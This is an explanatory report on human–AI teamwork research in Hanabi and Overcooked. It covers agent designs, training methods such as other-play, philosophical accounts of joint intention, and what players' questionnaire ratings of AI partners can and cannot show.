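# How people attribute teamwork and intention to AI partners in cooperative games

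## The games, the agents and what a rating of teamwork can mean

In studies of human–AI teamwork, a person and an AI agent often play a cooperative game, which they win or lose together. Two games recur in this research: Hanabi, a card game in which nobody sees their own hand, and a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The researchers record the team's score and afterwards ask the player whether the agent understood them, whether it was predictable, whether they trusted it and whether the two made a good team.

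Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked people who had just finished a game with an AI partner whether they agreed with the statement "The agent and I have good teamwork." A player who agrees may be saying very little about the agent, only that the game went well. But the player may also mean that the agent understood what the player was trying to do, or even that the two of them had taken on a task together and the agent was doing its part. Whether either of these claims about the agent is true depends on how it works, which can't be determined from the score.

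### How Hanabi and Overcooked make partners depend on each other

The Hanabi deck holds 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, running from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so only their partner can read them.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens and points out every card of one colour, or every card of one rank, in the partner's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. Players often play a card without knowing exactly what it is. If the card comes next in its stack, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when the team loses its third life, when all five stacks are complete,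 or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), who proposed Hanabi as a test for AI research in *The Hanabi Challenge*, point out that reported scores may not be comparable. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but much of the research literature counts the cards the team had played up to then.

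Bard and colleagues also worked out that literal hints cannot be enough, because a team can give at most 29 hints in a game (eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks). That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards they need, so they have to read more into a hint than it literally states. Suppose a player holds a single red card, the red 1, and the red stack is still empty. The partner hints "red". The hint gives only the colour, but the player can infer that nobody would use a token on this card unless it were worth playing, and so plays it. When partners settle on such a reading they have a convention, a shared way of reading an action that gives it more than its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues observe that human beginners already reason like this in their first game. A partner who does not will waste the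 hint, or misread it and discard a card the team needed.

In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, but neither knows what the other will do next. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that later researchers adopted. The cooks put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, fill a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. At every time step, both cooks act at once, and each can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of them. If both try to enter the same square, neither moves, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) specifies for its own version.

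Dividing the labour is a larger-scale problem than avoiding collisions. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of two cooks who waste a trip by each fetching a dish when only one soup is cooking. Carroll and colleagues describe how this happens with an AI partner. One soup is ready and a second pot still needs onions. Given where the two cooks stand, the best plan is for the person to add an onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the person is standing next to the dishes and goes for a plate. An agent that expects the person to follow the best plan also goes for a plate, and the second pot is left short of onions.

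How much the cooks need each other varies across the five kitchen layouts Carroll and colleagues used. Cramped Room and Coordination Ring mostly test whether the cooks can keep out of each other's way. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a position better suited to one part of the work, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round. Forced Coordination is the only layout where neither cook can serve a soup alone. In the other four, one busy cook can score respectably with a useless partner, so the score is a poor measure of cooperation.

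### Rule-based agents, learned agents and their training

A rule-based agent chooses its actions using rules that people wrote. The most important example here is SmartBot, a program that plays Hanabi. It tracks what both players publicly know about every card and uses that to choose its moves. Its rules assume that its partner is also a SmartBot. Bard and colleagues explain that when the partner plays differently, this tracking can fail and leave SmartBot with no possible identity for one of its own cards.

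A learned agent acquires its behaviour through training, which in these studies is mostly reinforcement learning. The agent plays an enormous number of games, and an algorithm gradually shifts its behaviour towards choices that led to higher scores. One of the Hanabi agents that Bard and colleagues tested needed 20 billion steps of play. The agent usually trains with a copy of itself, which is called self-play. The term also covers tests in which an agent plays with its own copy.

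Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write down what such training aims at. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of the two players, a policy being a rule that turns everything a player has observed so far into a choice of the next action. The value of the pair is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward that both players receive at step t, γ is a factor that can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the chance events of the game. Self-play training looks for the pair of policies with the highest J.

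That target does not favour conventions that an outsider could follow. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A code like this works very well between two copies of the same agent but confuses a partner who doesn't know it. Cross-play, which tests an agent with partners it did not train with, reveals the problem. In figures that Siu and colleagues collected, a learned Hanabi agent from 2019 called SAD averaged 24.0 points in self-play and 3.0 in cross-play.

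Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. A match scores 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth, and pulling different levers scores nothing. Agents from a self-play run settle on one of the nine full-point levers and score 1 with each other, but agents from another run may have settled on a different one. Strangers who choose at random among those nine levers match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. They would do far better to take the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

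The method in the paper's title, other-play, builds this reasoning into training. It maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ randomly relabels parts of the game that are interchangeable, such as the five colours in Hanabi. A private code that depends on "red" then stops working, since the partner's red may be the agent's blue. The resulting Hanabi agent scored 24.1 in self-play and 22.5 in cross-play, so by 2020 the large gap seen with SAD was nearly gone, at least between AI partners from separate training runs.

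This kind of cooperation with an unfamiliar partner, without practice together or prior agreement, is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues used the term strictly, for a setting in which several designers build agents separately and then have them play together once. The designers may agree on a general training method but not on strategies. Researchers also apply the term to human partners, even though people have not agreed to a training method. The guarantees that Hu and colleagues prove for other-play do not carry over to human partners.

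Both training targets consist only of a common score. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) calls Overcooked a common-payoff game because a delivery rewards both players equally. Neither target has a term for what the partner expects or for a commitment the partners have made together, and the only penalty for abandoning a partner is the points the team loses as a result. Training therefore favours breaking off a half-finished division of labour if that raises the expected score.

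Training could produce an agent that anticipates its partner without anyone asking for it, because anticipation may improve the score. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a check for this in Overcooked. The agent predicts the next state of the kitchen given its own move, and the researchers compare the partner's predicted position with its current one to work out which move the agent predicted. An agent that passes this check has a model of its partner's next step, but it could have one without any commitment to working together, much as a driver can predict a cyclist's turn.

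Other agents do have a "we" in their design. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* compares two kinds of computer-controlled hunters in a game where they must work together to corner one of several prey. One kind had learned only from a shared reward. The other kind reasoned as if a single imagined agent, "we", controlled all the hunters, and each hunter inferred from the team's movements which prey "we" were after. Teams of this second kind kept to one prey and performed well however many prey there were, while the reward-sharing teams did not. In one recorded hunt, the three reward-sharing hunters chased three different prey and caught none, although all three would have gained from a catch.

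### Joint intention and joint commitment

Philosophers have asked for decades what separates acting together from acting side by side. An example from John Searle, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, shows why observation alone may not settle the question. People scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, but an observer could not tell this from the movements. A person playing with an AI agent is in roughly the same position as that observer, because they can see the agent's moves but not what produces them.

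For Michael Bratman, the difference lies in how people's intentions fit together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) lists five conditions for what he calls shared intention, or joint intention in this report. Suppose Ruth and Tom are carrying a heavy table into the garden.

1. Each intends that the two of them carry the table out. Ruth does not merely intend to lift her end.
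2. Each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention. It would not do for Ruth to trick Tom into holding the table up while she pushes.
3. Each intends that their plans for the details fit together, and that they respond to one another on the way. If Tom is walking backwards and slows down at the step, Ruth slows down too.
4. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, other things being equal. If Tom gives up, Ruth has no use for her end of the table.
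5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman presents these conditions as sufficient for acting together, but allows that there may be other ways to do so. He also allows that much of the content may be implicit, showing only in how people are disposed to react. He is firmer that skilful mutual adjustment is not enough, since pedestrians on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other without walking together. Much of the good movement in an Overcooked kitchen could be this kind of adjustment.

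Margaret Gilbert puts obligation at the centre of her account. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she argues that people act together when they act in the light of a joint commitment to a goal. In the basic case, they create the commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and all of them know this. No one can then cancel it alone. If Ruth puts down her end of the table halfway across the lawn and says she is going home, Tom, unlike a neighbour watching over the fence, has the standing to demand an explanation and to demand that she pick it up again. Ruth owed it to Tom to get his agreement first. Gilbert distinguishes this duty from a moral one, since burglars carrying a stolen table also have it towards each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers find the ban on leaving without agreement too strict.

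A group can satisfy one account without satisfying the other. Bratman thinks a string quartet can play together without any obligations among its members, because their interlocking intentions are enough. Gilbert allows a joint commitment between people who each privately hope it will fail. For someone judging an AI partner, Bratman's account suggests asking whether the agent would adjust its plans to the player's and help if the player got stuck, while Gilbert's suggests asking whether the player would have a right to complain if the agent simply stopped.

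On either view, having the same goal is not enough for a shared intention. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, imagines a man who says that he and a friend are going shopping. If someone replied, "I see: you intend to go and she intends to go", he would protest that this was not what he said. The scoring rules of Hanabi and Overcooked give both players the same goal, but this does not establish whether the players intend anything jointly.

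### What the questionnaires ask

A player's rating can reflect at least four judgements. In goal attribution, the player takes the agent to be trying to achieve something. In understanding attribution, the player takes the agent to grasp what the player intends. In joint-intention attribution, the player also takes the two of them to be committed to acting together. In team evaluation, the player judges that the cooperation went well. This last judgement need not involve any belief about the agent's mind, since a player can be pleased with a game because of lucky cards.

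Questionnaires rarely separate these. The statements in the table come from the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, the team scales in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), and three Overcooked-style studies: *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022), *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) and *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025). The partner in the 2024 study was an agent driven by a language model. The statements are sorted by their most natural reading, and several could fit in a different category.

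| Judgement | Statement | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Goal attribution | "I understand the agent's intentions." | Siu and colleagues |
| Goal attribution | The agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve." | Attig and colleagues |
| Goal attribution | "The agent and I are working on the same goal" | *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* |
| Understanding attribution | "The agent does not understand my intentions." | Siu and colleagues |
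| Understanding attribution | The agent "knew enough of my goals to collaborate with me." | Attig and colleagues |
| Understanding attribution | The partner "perceived accurately what tasks I was trying to accomplish." | *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* |
| Joint-intention attribution | "The agent and I were a team." | Attig and colleagues |
| Joint-intention attribution | "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me." | Attig and colleagues |
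| Joint-intention attribution | "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them." | *Who is Helping Whom?* |
| Team evaluation | "The team is playing well." | Siu and colleagues |
| Team evaluation | "The agent and I have good teamwork." | Siu and colleagues |

The statements under joint intention are the weakest measures in the table. Responding to someone's attempts to cooperate meets only part of Bratman's third condition and none of the other four. A player can agree that "We were a team" simply as a compliment. The table has no statement close to Gilbert's test, such as one about whether the agent would have let the player down by abandoning a plan. A high rating on any statement under joint intention is at best indirect evidence that the player saw a joint commitment.

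Attig and colleagues hold that a real sense of being a team involves joint commitment, and that this sense can arise only if the player sees the partner, at least minimally, as pursuing goals and making decisions. Attributing goals to the partner would then be a precondition for attributing joint intention. Other researchers ask about neither. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) groups its questions under fluency, contribution, trust and capability, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance. A player can rate a team's fluency or balance of work without thinking about what the partner intends.

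Trust does not fit neatly into any one of the four judgements. Siu and colleagues use a standard definition from John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. By this definition, a person can trust a partner because it seems loyal, or simply because it has rarely made a mistake.

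Research on robot motion uses two related terms. An agent is predictable if its actions match what its partner expects, and legible if its actions show its goal. If a kitchen has two pots side by side, the partner may expect the cook to walk straight towards them, but for most of the way that path doesn't show which pot the cook is heading for. A cook who veers left early takes a slightly odd route but makes the goal clear. Anca Dragan and colleagues, whom Siu and colleagues cite, argue that the two qualities trade off in this way and that legibility matters more in close collaboration. Siu and colleagues expect the same of Hanabi, where partners have little to go on besides each other's moves.

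All the statements in the table are Likert items, which players answer on a graded scale. Siu and colleagues used seven points, Attig and colleagues six, and *Who is Helping Whom?* five, so the raw averages are not directly comparable. An answer of 4 is in the middle of a seven-point scale, 60 per cent of the way up a six-point scale and 75 per cent of the way up a five-point scale. Some statements are also worded negatively. Agreement with "I do not trust the agent" is an unfavourable rating, and analysts have to allow for that before they combine it with other answers.

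What players know about their partner can affect their answers. Siu and colleagues used a single-blind design, in which the researchers know which condition a participant is in but the participant does not. Each person played three games with one agent and three with another, in varying order, without being told which was which. This keeps an agent's reputation out of the ratings, but the players still knew that both partners were machines. Attig and colleagues, who also included human partners, hid whether the partner was a person or a program during the games but disclosed it before the questionnaire, so players knew it when they gave their ratings.

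## Hanabi agents designed to signal and read intentions

Human Hanabi players look for a purpose behind a hint, so an agent that hints without one can mislead them. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, designed an agent to address this problem. In their example, a player holds four red cards, none of them playable. Hinting "red" tells the player a lot about the hand, but a human will probably ask why the partner mentioned red just now and conclude that one of the cards is ready to play. Eger and colleagues link this habit to Daniel Dennett's observation that people treat a system as pursuing goals as long as it behaves more or less rationally. In their experiment, 224 people played with the agent or a simpler baseline and rated how much they enjoyed playing and how intentional their partner's play seemed.

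The design borrows from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who described four maxims that people follow in conversation. Eger and colleagues rely mainly on two. The maxim of relation is that a remark should be relevant, so the agent gives hints only about cards the player can act on now. The maxim of manner is that a remark should not be ambiguous or obscure, so the agent assumes that a hint about certain cards will make the player act on those cards and not draw conclusions about the others. Markus Eger's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, apply the other two maxims to the game. The maxim of quality is met because the rules forbid false hints, and the maxim of quantity is met because the agent does not repeat what the player already knows.

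### How the agent chooses a hint

On its turn, the agent works down a fixed list. It plays a card if it knows the card is playable. Otherwise, it discards a card it knows the team no longer needs. If it has no such card, it looks for a hint worth giving, and if it finds none, it discards the card whose loss it expects to lower the team's score the least. Eger and colleagues took this order from their baseline, an agent called Outer State that Hirotaka Osawa published in 2015. They changed how the agent picks hints and discards.

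To pick a hint, the agent tracks what the player knows. For each card in the player's hand, it stores a table of the 25 possible identities and how many copies of each the player can't yet account for. If the agent hints "red", the non-red entries for each red card drop to zero. Unlike SmartBot, which expects its partner to be a copy of itself, the agent bases its predictions on assumptions about how a person reads hints.

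1. It assigns an intention to each of the player's cards. The intention is "play" if the card comes next on its stack, "discard" if the card is useless, "may discard" if the team still needs the card but another copy remains, and "keep" otherwise.
2. It predicts how the player would react to each legal hint. If a card that the hint points out might be playable, as far as the player would then know, the prediction is that the player plays it. If the card can't be playable but might be expendable, the prediction is a discard. In all other cases the player keeps the card.
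3. It compares the predictions with the intentions. It rejects a hint if the player would play a card not meant for playing, or discard one that the player should play or keep. Otherwise the hint earns 3 points for each expected play, 2 for each discard of a useless card and 1 for each discard of an expendable one. The agent gives the hint with the highest total, as long as that total is above zero.

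Suppose a red 1 is the only card played or discarded so far. The player has had no hints and holds a blue 1, a yellow 1, another red 1, a green 3 and a white 5. The intentions are "play" for the blue 1 and the yellow 1, "discard" for the red 1, "may discard" for the green 3 and "keep" for the white 5.

| Hint | Cards it points out | Predicted reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1s" | blue 1, yellow 1, red 1 | play them | rejected, since the red 1 is useless |
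| "blue" | blue 1 | play it | 3 points |
| "yellow" | yellow 1 | play it | 3 points |
| "red" | red 1 | play it, as it might be the red 2 | rejected |
| "green" | green 3 | play it, as it might be the green 1 | rejected |
| "white" | white 5 | play it, as it might be the white 1 | rejected |
| "3s" | green 3 | discard it | 1 point |
| "5s" | white 5 | keep it | 0 points |

"Blue" and "yellow" tie, and the agent gives whichever it checked first. The hint "1s" loses only because the player holds a red 1. If that card were a green 4, "1s" would score 6 points and win.

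The baseline chooses its hint for the same hand less carefully. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) summarises the baseline's rules from the published code. The baseline picks a playable card in the player's hand and names either its colour or its rank at random, so here it would say "1s" half the time. A player who then played one of the three 1s at random would lose a life one time in three.

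### Reading the player's hints

Eger and colleagues tested two versions of their agent. The hint-giving version uses intentions to choose its hints and discards, but plays a card only when it is certain the card is playable. The full version also interprets the hints it receives by running the prediction step on its own hand, to predict what a person would do after each hint. It chooses playing over discarding, and takes the leftmost card if several qualify.

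Suppose again that only the red 1 is on the table, and the player hints "2s", pointing out one card in the agent's hand. Of the five possible 2s, only the red one is playable. The hint-giving version waits for more information. The full version plays the card because it assumes the player would not have pointed it out unless it was playable. If the player only meant the hint for later, the team loses a life.

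The two versions perform very differently with other programs. In simulations of 10,000 games per pairing, the baseline averaged 12.8 points with a copy of itself, the hint-giving version 12.6 and the full version 17.1. The hint-giving version gives hints that its partner has to interpret but doesn't interpret any itself, so two copies stall for lack of certainty. Paired with the full version, it averaged 14.6. The full version and the baseline averaged only 6.9 together, because the baseline sometimes falls back on random hints, which the full version treats as instructions. Agents driven by language models seem less prone to such breakdowns. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed pairs of these agents consistently scored between the two agents' self-play scores.

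### How people played with the three versions

Eger and colleagues recruited players through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and a Reddit forum for board games. Each person first played one game in a web browser with a randomly chosen version of the agent, without knowing which. The baseline was played by 79 people, the hint-giving version by 73 and the full version by 72. These first games used only five deck orders, to reduce the effect of differences between shuffles. After a survey, players could continue with a new random version and a fresh shuffle each time, and altogether they played 1,211 games. The sample leaned heavily towards keen players, and 148 said they played board or card games very often.

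In the first games, people scored higher with the hint-giving version than with the baseline (p < 0.0001). The full version produced some of the best games but also many poor ones, and its results differed from those of the hint-giving version (p = 0.0295). Its advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.0715). Over all 1,211 games, however, the full version scored significantly higher than the baseline (p < 0.0001) and no longer differed significantly from the hint-giving version. Scores with the full version rose slightly as players gained experience, while scores with the baseline fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that players came to expect purposeful hints and then read purpose into the baseline's hints too.

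In their overview of earlier results, Siu and colleagues list an average of 15.0 points for the hint-giving version with people. It scored less, 12.6, with a copy of itself, probably because people interpreted its hints and the copy did not. Eger and colleagues used lenient scoring, which lets a team keep its points after losing a third life. The averages are much lower under the published rules. Across a larger public collection of 2,040 games from the same project, Fukushima and colleagues found averages of 12.1 points with the hint-giving version and 2.9 with the baseline.

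Fukushima and colleagues also used the same collection to examine whether people read more into hints than their literal content. For every card a person played, they calculated the chance of failure from that literal content and the visible cards, then compared it with how often the plays failed.

| | Baseline | Hint-giving version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards pointed out by the agent's hints that were playable | 43.5% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
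| Chance of failure of the cards people played, going by literal content | 40.6% | 37.9% | 38.5% |
| Human plays that failed | 34.4% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| Human plays directly after a hint that failed | 30.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Judged by the literal content of the hints, people's plays were about equally risky with all three partners, but they failed about half as often with the two intentional versions. The baseline's hints gave slightly more literal information, each ruling out 39 per cent of the possible identities across the whole hand, compared with about 36 per cent for the intentional versions. Two very active participants account for 53 per cent of the human plays, but the pattern does not depend on them. For all 22 people who played at least three games each with the baseline and the full version, the success rate exceeded the odds implied by the literal hints by a wider margin with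 the full version.

The full version benefited from people's hints in a similar way. Based on the hints' literal content alone, the cards it played had a 32.3 per cent chance of failing, but only 15.4 per cent failed. This suggests that people chose their hints with a purpose, often the one the agent's rule assumed.

Still, players could have benefited from the agent's hints without thinking about its mind. Fukushima and colleagues also simulated a program that plays whichever card a hint points out. With a partner that hints playable cards, the program's plays succeeded as much as 15.5 percentage points more often than the literal content of the hints would predict. A person who had learned only that hinted cards are usually playable would likewise do well.

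### How intentional and how enjoyable the agents seemed

In a survey, players rated how intentional or goal-directed the agent's play had been, from never to always performing goal-directed actions. They also rated the agent's skill and how much they had liked playing with it. Players who saw more intention tended to like the agent more (Kendall's τ = 0.45, p < 0.0001) and to think it more skilful (τ = 0.52, p < 0.0001). Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.45 means that in nearly three out of four pairs of players, the one who rated the agent as more intentional also liked it more.

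Eger and colleagues take these correlations as further evidence that players prefer agents that act intentionally. But a good game could also produce them by raising all three ratings. A player who has just scored 20 points has reason to like the partner, think it skilful and assume its moves had a purpose. The correlations don't control for score, so they can't separate these explanations.

Comparing the three versions would be more informative, because players were randomly assigned to them. In NC State's news release *Making AI 'Intentional'*, Chris Martens says that players found the full version more fun and more intentional than the other programs. However, the paper's results section includes neither an average intentionality rating for each version nor a test of the difference.

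The results section compares enjoyment among players who reached similar scores. Among those who scored 13 to 18 points, 10 of the 14 who had played with the full version (71 per cent) rated their enjoyment at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 7 of the 33 who had played with the hint-giving version (21 per cent). The groups are small, and the difference again falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0827). The versions did not differ significantly in any other score range either. Of the 17 people who scored above 18 with the full version, 15 gave a rating of 3 or more, a significantly higher share than among those who scored 13 to 18 with the hint-giving version. But these two groups differ in their scores as well as their partners. The full version's reading of hints may have made the game more pleasant, but the evidence is weak.

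### Agents that players take for people

Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, tried a related design called Implicature AI. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Siu and colleagues describe the agent as rule-based and derived from Grice's maxims, like Eger's, and report that it averaged about 15 points with people and 18.9 with itself. Liang and colleagues compared it with an agent that chose the hints that most narrowed down the possible cards. Fukushima and colleagues report that the study produced 246 completed surveys, and that 41 per cent of the people paired with Implicature AI judged their teammate to be human, compared with 24 per cent of those paired with the other agent.

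As Siu and colleagues point out, this was the only significant survey result that Liang and colleagues reported. Even so, more than half of the people who played with Implicature AI did not judge it to be human. It is also hard to infer from this answer what players thought about their partner's intentions. Someone who believed the partner was human may well have assumed that it understood them and was committed to the game with them, but they could also have only recognised a familiar style of hinting.

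Osawa's 2015 work included an agent that infers its own cards from its partner's hints. For each hand it might be holding, the agent works out which hint it would have given a partner with that hand, then rules out the hand if that hint differs from the one it received. Osawa, Kawagoe and colleagues later found, in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression* (2021), that the more accurately an agent estimated its own cards in this way, the more players perceived humanity, likeability, intelligence and communication skill in it. They analyzed only games in which such a simulation of the partner was likely to succeed, so the result provides little evidence about how players react when an agent misreads them.

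In another of their experiments, the agent varied its thinking time according to the priority of its action. Players who noticed the difference found this agent smarter than one with a normal thinking time. The researchers had added the delays to imitate a person thinking hard, so the impression of intelligence came partly from pauses unrelated to how well the agent understood the players.

An agent can also learn from how long the player takes to act. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020), the follow-up to Eger's first study, describes two variants of the agent that interpret the player's actions in different ways and also consider their timing. Players who take longer are typically less certain, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* slides, so the agent should read less into a slow hint or play than a quick one. The researchers ran one experiment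 on the agents' intentional behaviour and another on how they interpreted the player. The second showed that timing can help the agent interpret players, but this result doesn't show whether players feel understood.

### What the agents contain, and what the rating measures

Besides a common score, Eger's agents represent what the player knows and what the player should do with each card. The full version also treats the player's hints as messages about what the agent should do. This resembles Bratman's second condition for a joint intention in one respect, because the agent aims to reach the goal through the player's own choices and avoids giving hints that would mislead the player.

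But an "intention" in this program is a label that a few rules attach to a card. The agent recomputes the labels from the stacks and the player's hand whenever it considers a hint. If the player draws a card that makes a different hint score higher, the agent gives that hint, regardless of what the previous one led the player to expect. The agent lacks the joint commitment that Gilbert describes, because it has no representation of a plan that both partners have accepted and no rule that would make it stick to one or seek the player's agreement before dropping it.

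Eger (2017) writes in *Intentional Agents for Epistemic Games* that people expect an agent to work towards a goal and to be committed to achieving it. This expectation concerns a single agent's commitment to its own goal, so an opponent could also meet it, such as a chess program that pursues an attack for ten moves.

The intentionality question in the 2017 survey is also limited. It is about goal-directed actions, so on its most natural reading it measures goal attribution, mixed with some team evaluation if a good score raises every rating. It doesn't cover whether the agent was acting together with the player, or whether it understood what the player meant, which is what distinguishes the full version from the hint-giving one. Players could give the agent the top rating because it had interpreted their hints correctly all game, or merely because they had noticed that the agent's own hints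 always had a purpose.

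## Two Hanabi agents with similar scores and different ratings

A good score may have raised all the ratings in Eger's survey. One way to avoid this problem is to compare agents with which people get similar scores. Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory made such a comparison unintentionally in 2021. They had expected people to score higher with Other-Play, the learned agent with the best published cross-play results at the time, than with the rule-based SmartBot, and to like it better. They found no significant difference in the scores, and the players preferred SmartBot.

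### What SmartBot's rules do

SmartBot is one of Arthur O'Dwyer's Hanabi programs. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) describes two simpler ones. ValueBot plays a card when its information guarantees that the card is playable, hints about valuable cards and prefers to discard its oldest card. HolmesBot plays similarly but draws further inferences and uses the team's spare lives. SmartBot also tracks the difference between the information both players have and what only it can see.

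Bard and colleagues point out that this lets SmartBot act on information its partner doesn't know it has. Suppose both players know that one of SmartBot's cards is a 5. The red, yellow and blue 5s are already on the table, the green stack is at 4 and the white stack is lower. Since the deck has only one 5 of each colour, the card must be the green 5 or the white 5. If SmartBot sees the white 5 in its partner's hand, it deduces its own card is the green 5 and plays it at once. The partner can't see the white 5 and might otherwise have spent a hint on SmartBot's card.

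SmartBot will also risk a life by playing a card it is unsure of. This behaviour is optional, and in two-player games it raises the average score and the share of perfect games. Playing with a copy of itself, SmartBot averaged 23.0 points and reached the full 25 in 29.6 per cent of games.

*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) counts SmartBot among the best programs that use human conventions. O'Dwyer mentions a few such conventions in a blog post, *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), though not as a description of SmartBot. One is that players who must discard should choose their oldest unknown card, because nobody has thought it worth a hint. Another is that a hint about one specific card probably means "play it now".

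Still, SmartBot's rules assume that its partner is another SmartBot, so there was little reason to expect it to do well with people. Siu and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested it with human partners. When Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents, it crashed because those agents made moves that its rules assume nobody would make.

### What Other-Play's training removes and what it leaves

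In Hanabi, the training objective that Hu and colleagues gave Other-Play is to find the policy

π* = arg max E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is one of the 120 ways to rename the five colours, all equally likely, and E_φ is the average over them. If φ swaps red and green, the policy φ(π₂) treats a red hint exactly as π₂ treats a green one. In practice, each copy of the agent sees every training game through its own random renaming.

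Agents trained by ordinary self-play develop codes that this procedure would break. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Under Other-Play, a code tied to one colour works only if the renaming leaves that colour in place, which it does in 24 of the 120 cases. In the rest, the team loses points by using the code, so training discourages it.

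But if a hint of *any* colour means "play your fifth card", renaming the colours doesn't change the rule, so two copies always agree on it and it keeps its full value in the formula. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that had learned this convention, though Siu and colleagues, citing them, describe it as a signal to discard the fifth card. Codes based on ranks or on a card's position in the hand can also survive, because the training renames only colours. It could not shuffle the ranks as well, since a 1 must be played before a 2.

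Siu and colleagues used an agent that was also trained to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown. Hu and colleagues had already tested an agent of this type with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with it and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with the self-play agent, although 45 per cent of the Other-Play games ended with the loss of the third life. Hu and colleagues measured only scores, so their experiment does not show whether people liked the agent.

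### The experiment and the scores

Siu and colleagues ran their single-blind sessions by video call with 29 adults. Participants learned the rules and played a practice game, then played three games with each agent. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants, which mattered because people improved with practice, scoring significantly more in their second set of games than in their first (p = 0.009). Players responded to 12 statements after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end. The highest scorer received an extra $50 gift card, so players had some reason to care about points.

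The agents' scores did not differ significantly in the statistical model (t(158) = 0.374, p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good partners, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 71 per cent of the time. This does not mean that the agents probably are equally good. Showing that they are would require ruling out differences large enough to matter, and the paper gives no margin of error for the comparison. The model's estimate for the effect of practice between the two sets has a standard error of about 2 points. If the comparison between agents was about as precise, a true difference of 3 or 4 points in either direction would also fit the data.

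Individual results varied widely, partly because the researchers did not control which decks people received. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Four of the five people with the largest score gaps between the agents did better with Other-Play. The fifth, who had the largest gap, scored 57 points higher with SmartBot.

Three participants reached 24 points with Other-Play, one of them twice. Yet when asked which agent they had preferred playing with, all three gave the most extreme answer in favour of SmartBot, including the person who had scored twice as much with Other-Play.

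Across all games, the score correlated only weakly with players' agreement that the team was playing well (r = 0.275) and that the game had gone well (r = 0.280), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation in each rating. Players' ratings of their own play and of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with the score. Players were judging the agent largely on something other than the score, so the worry about Eger's survey, that a good result raises every rating, applies much less here.

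### How the ratings depended on experience

Participants rated their own experience with Hanabi on a seven-point scale. The table gives the p-values for some of the statements they rated after each game. The last column is for tests of whether the gap between the two agents changed with experience. A dash means Siu and colleagues reported no significant effect.

| Statement | Agent | Experience | Agent and experience combined |
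|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent and I have good teamwork." | 0.011 | – | 0.003 |
| "I feel comfortable playing with this agent." | 0.001 | – | < 0.001 |
| "The agent does not understand my intentions." | – | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| "I understand the agent's intentions." | – | – | 0.024 |
| "The team is playing well." | – | – | 0.039 |
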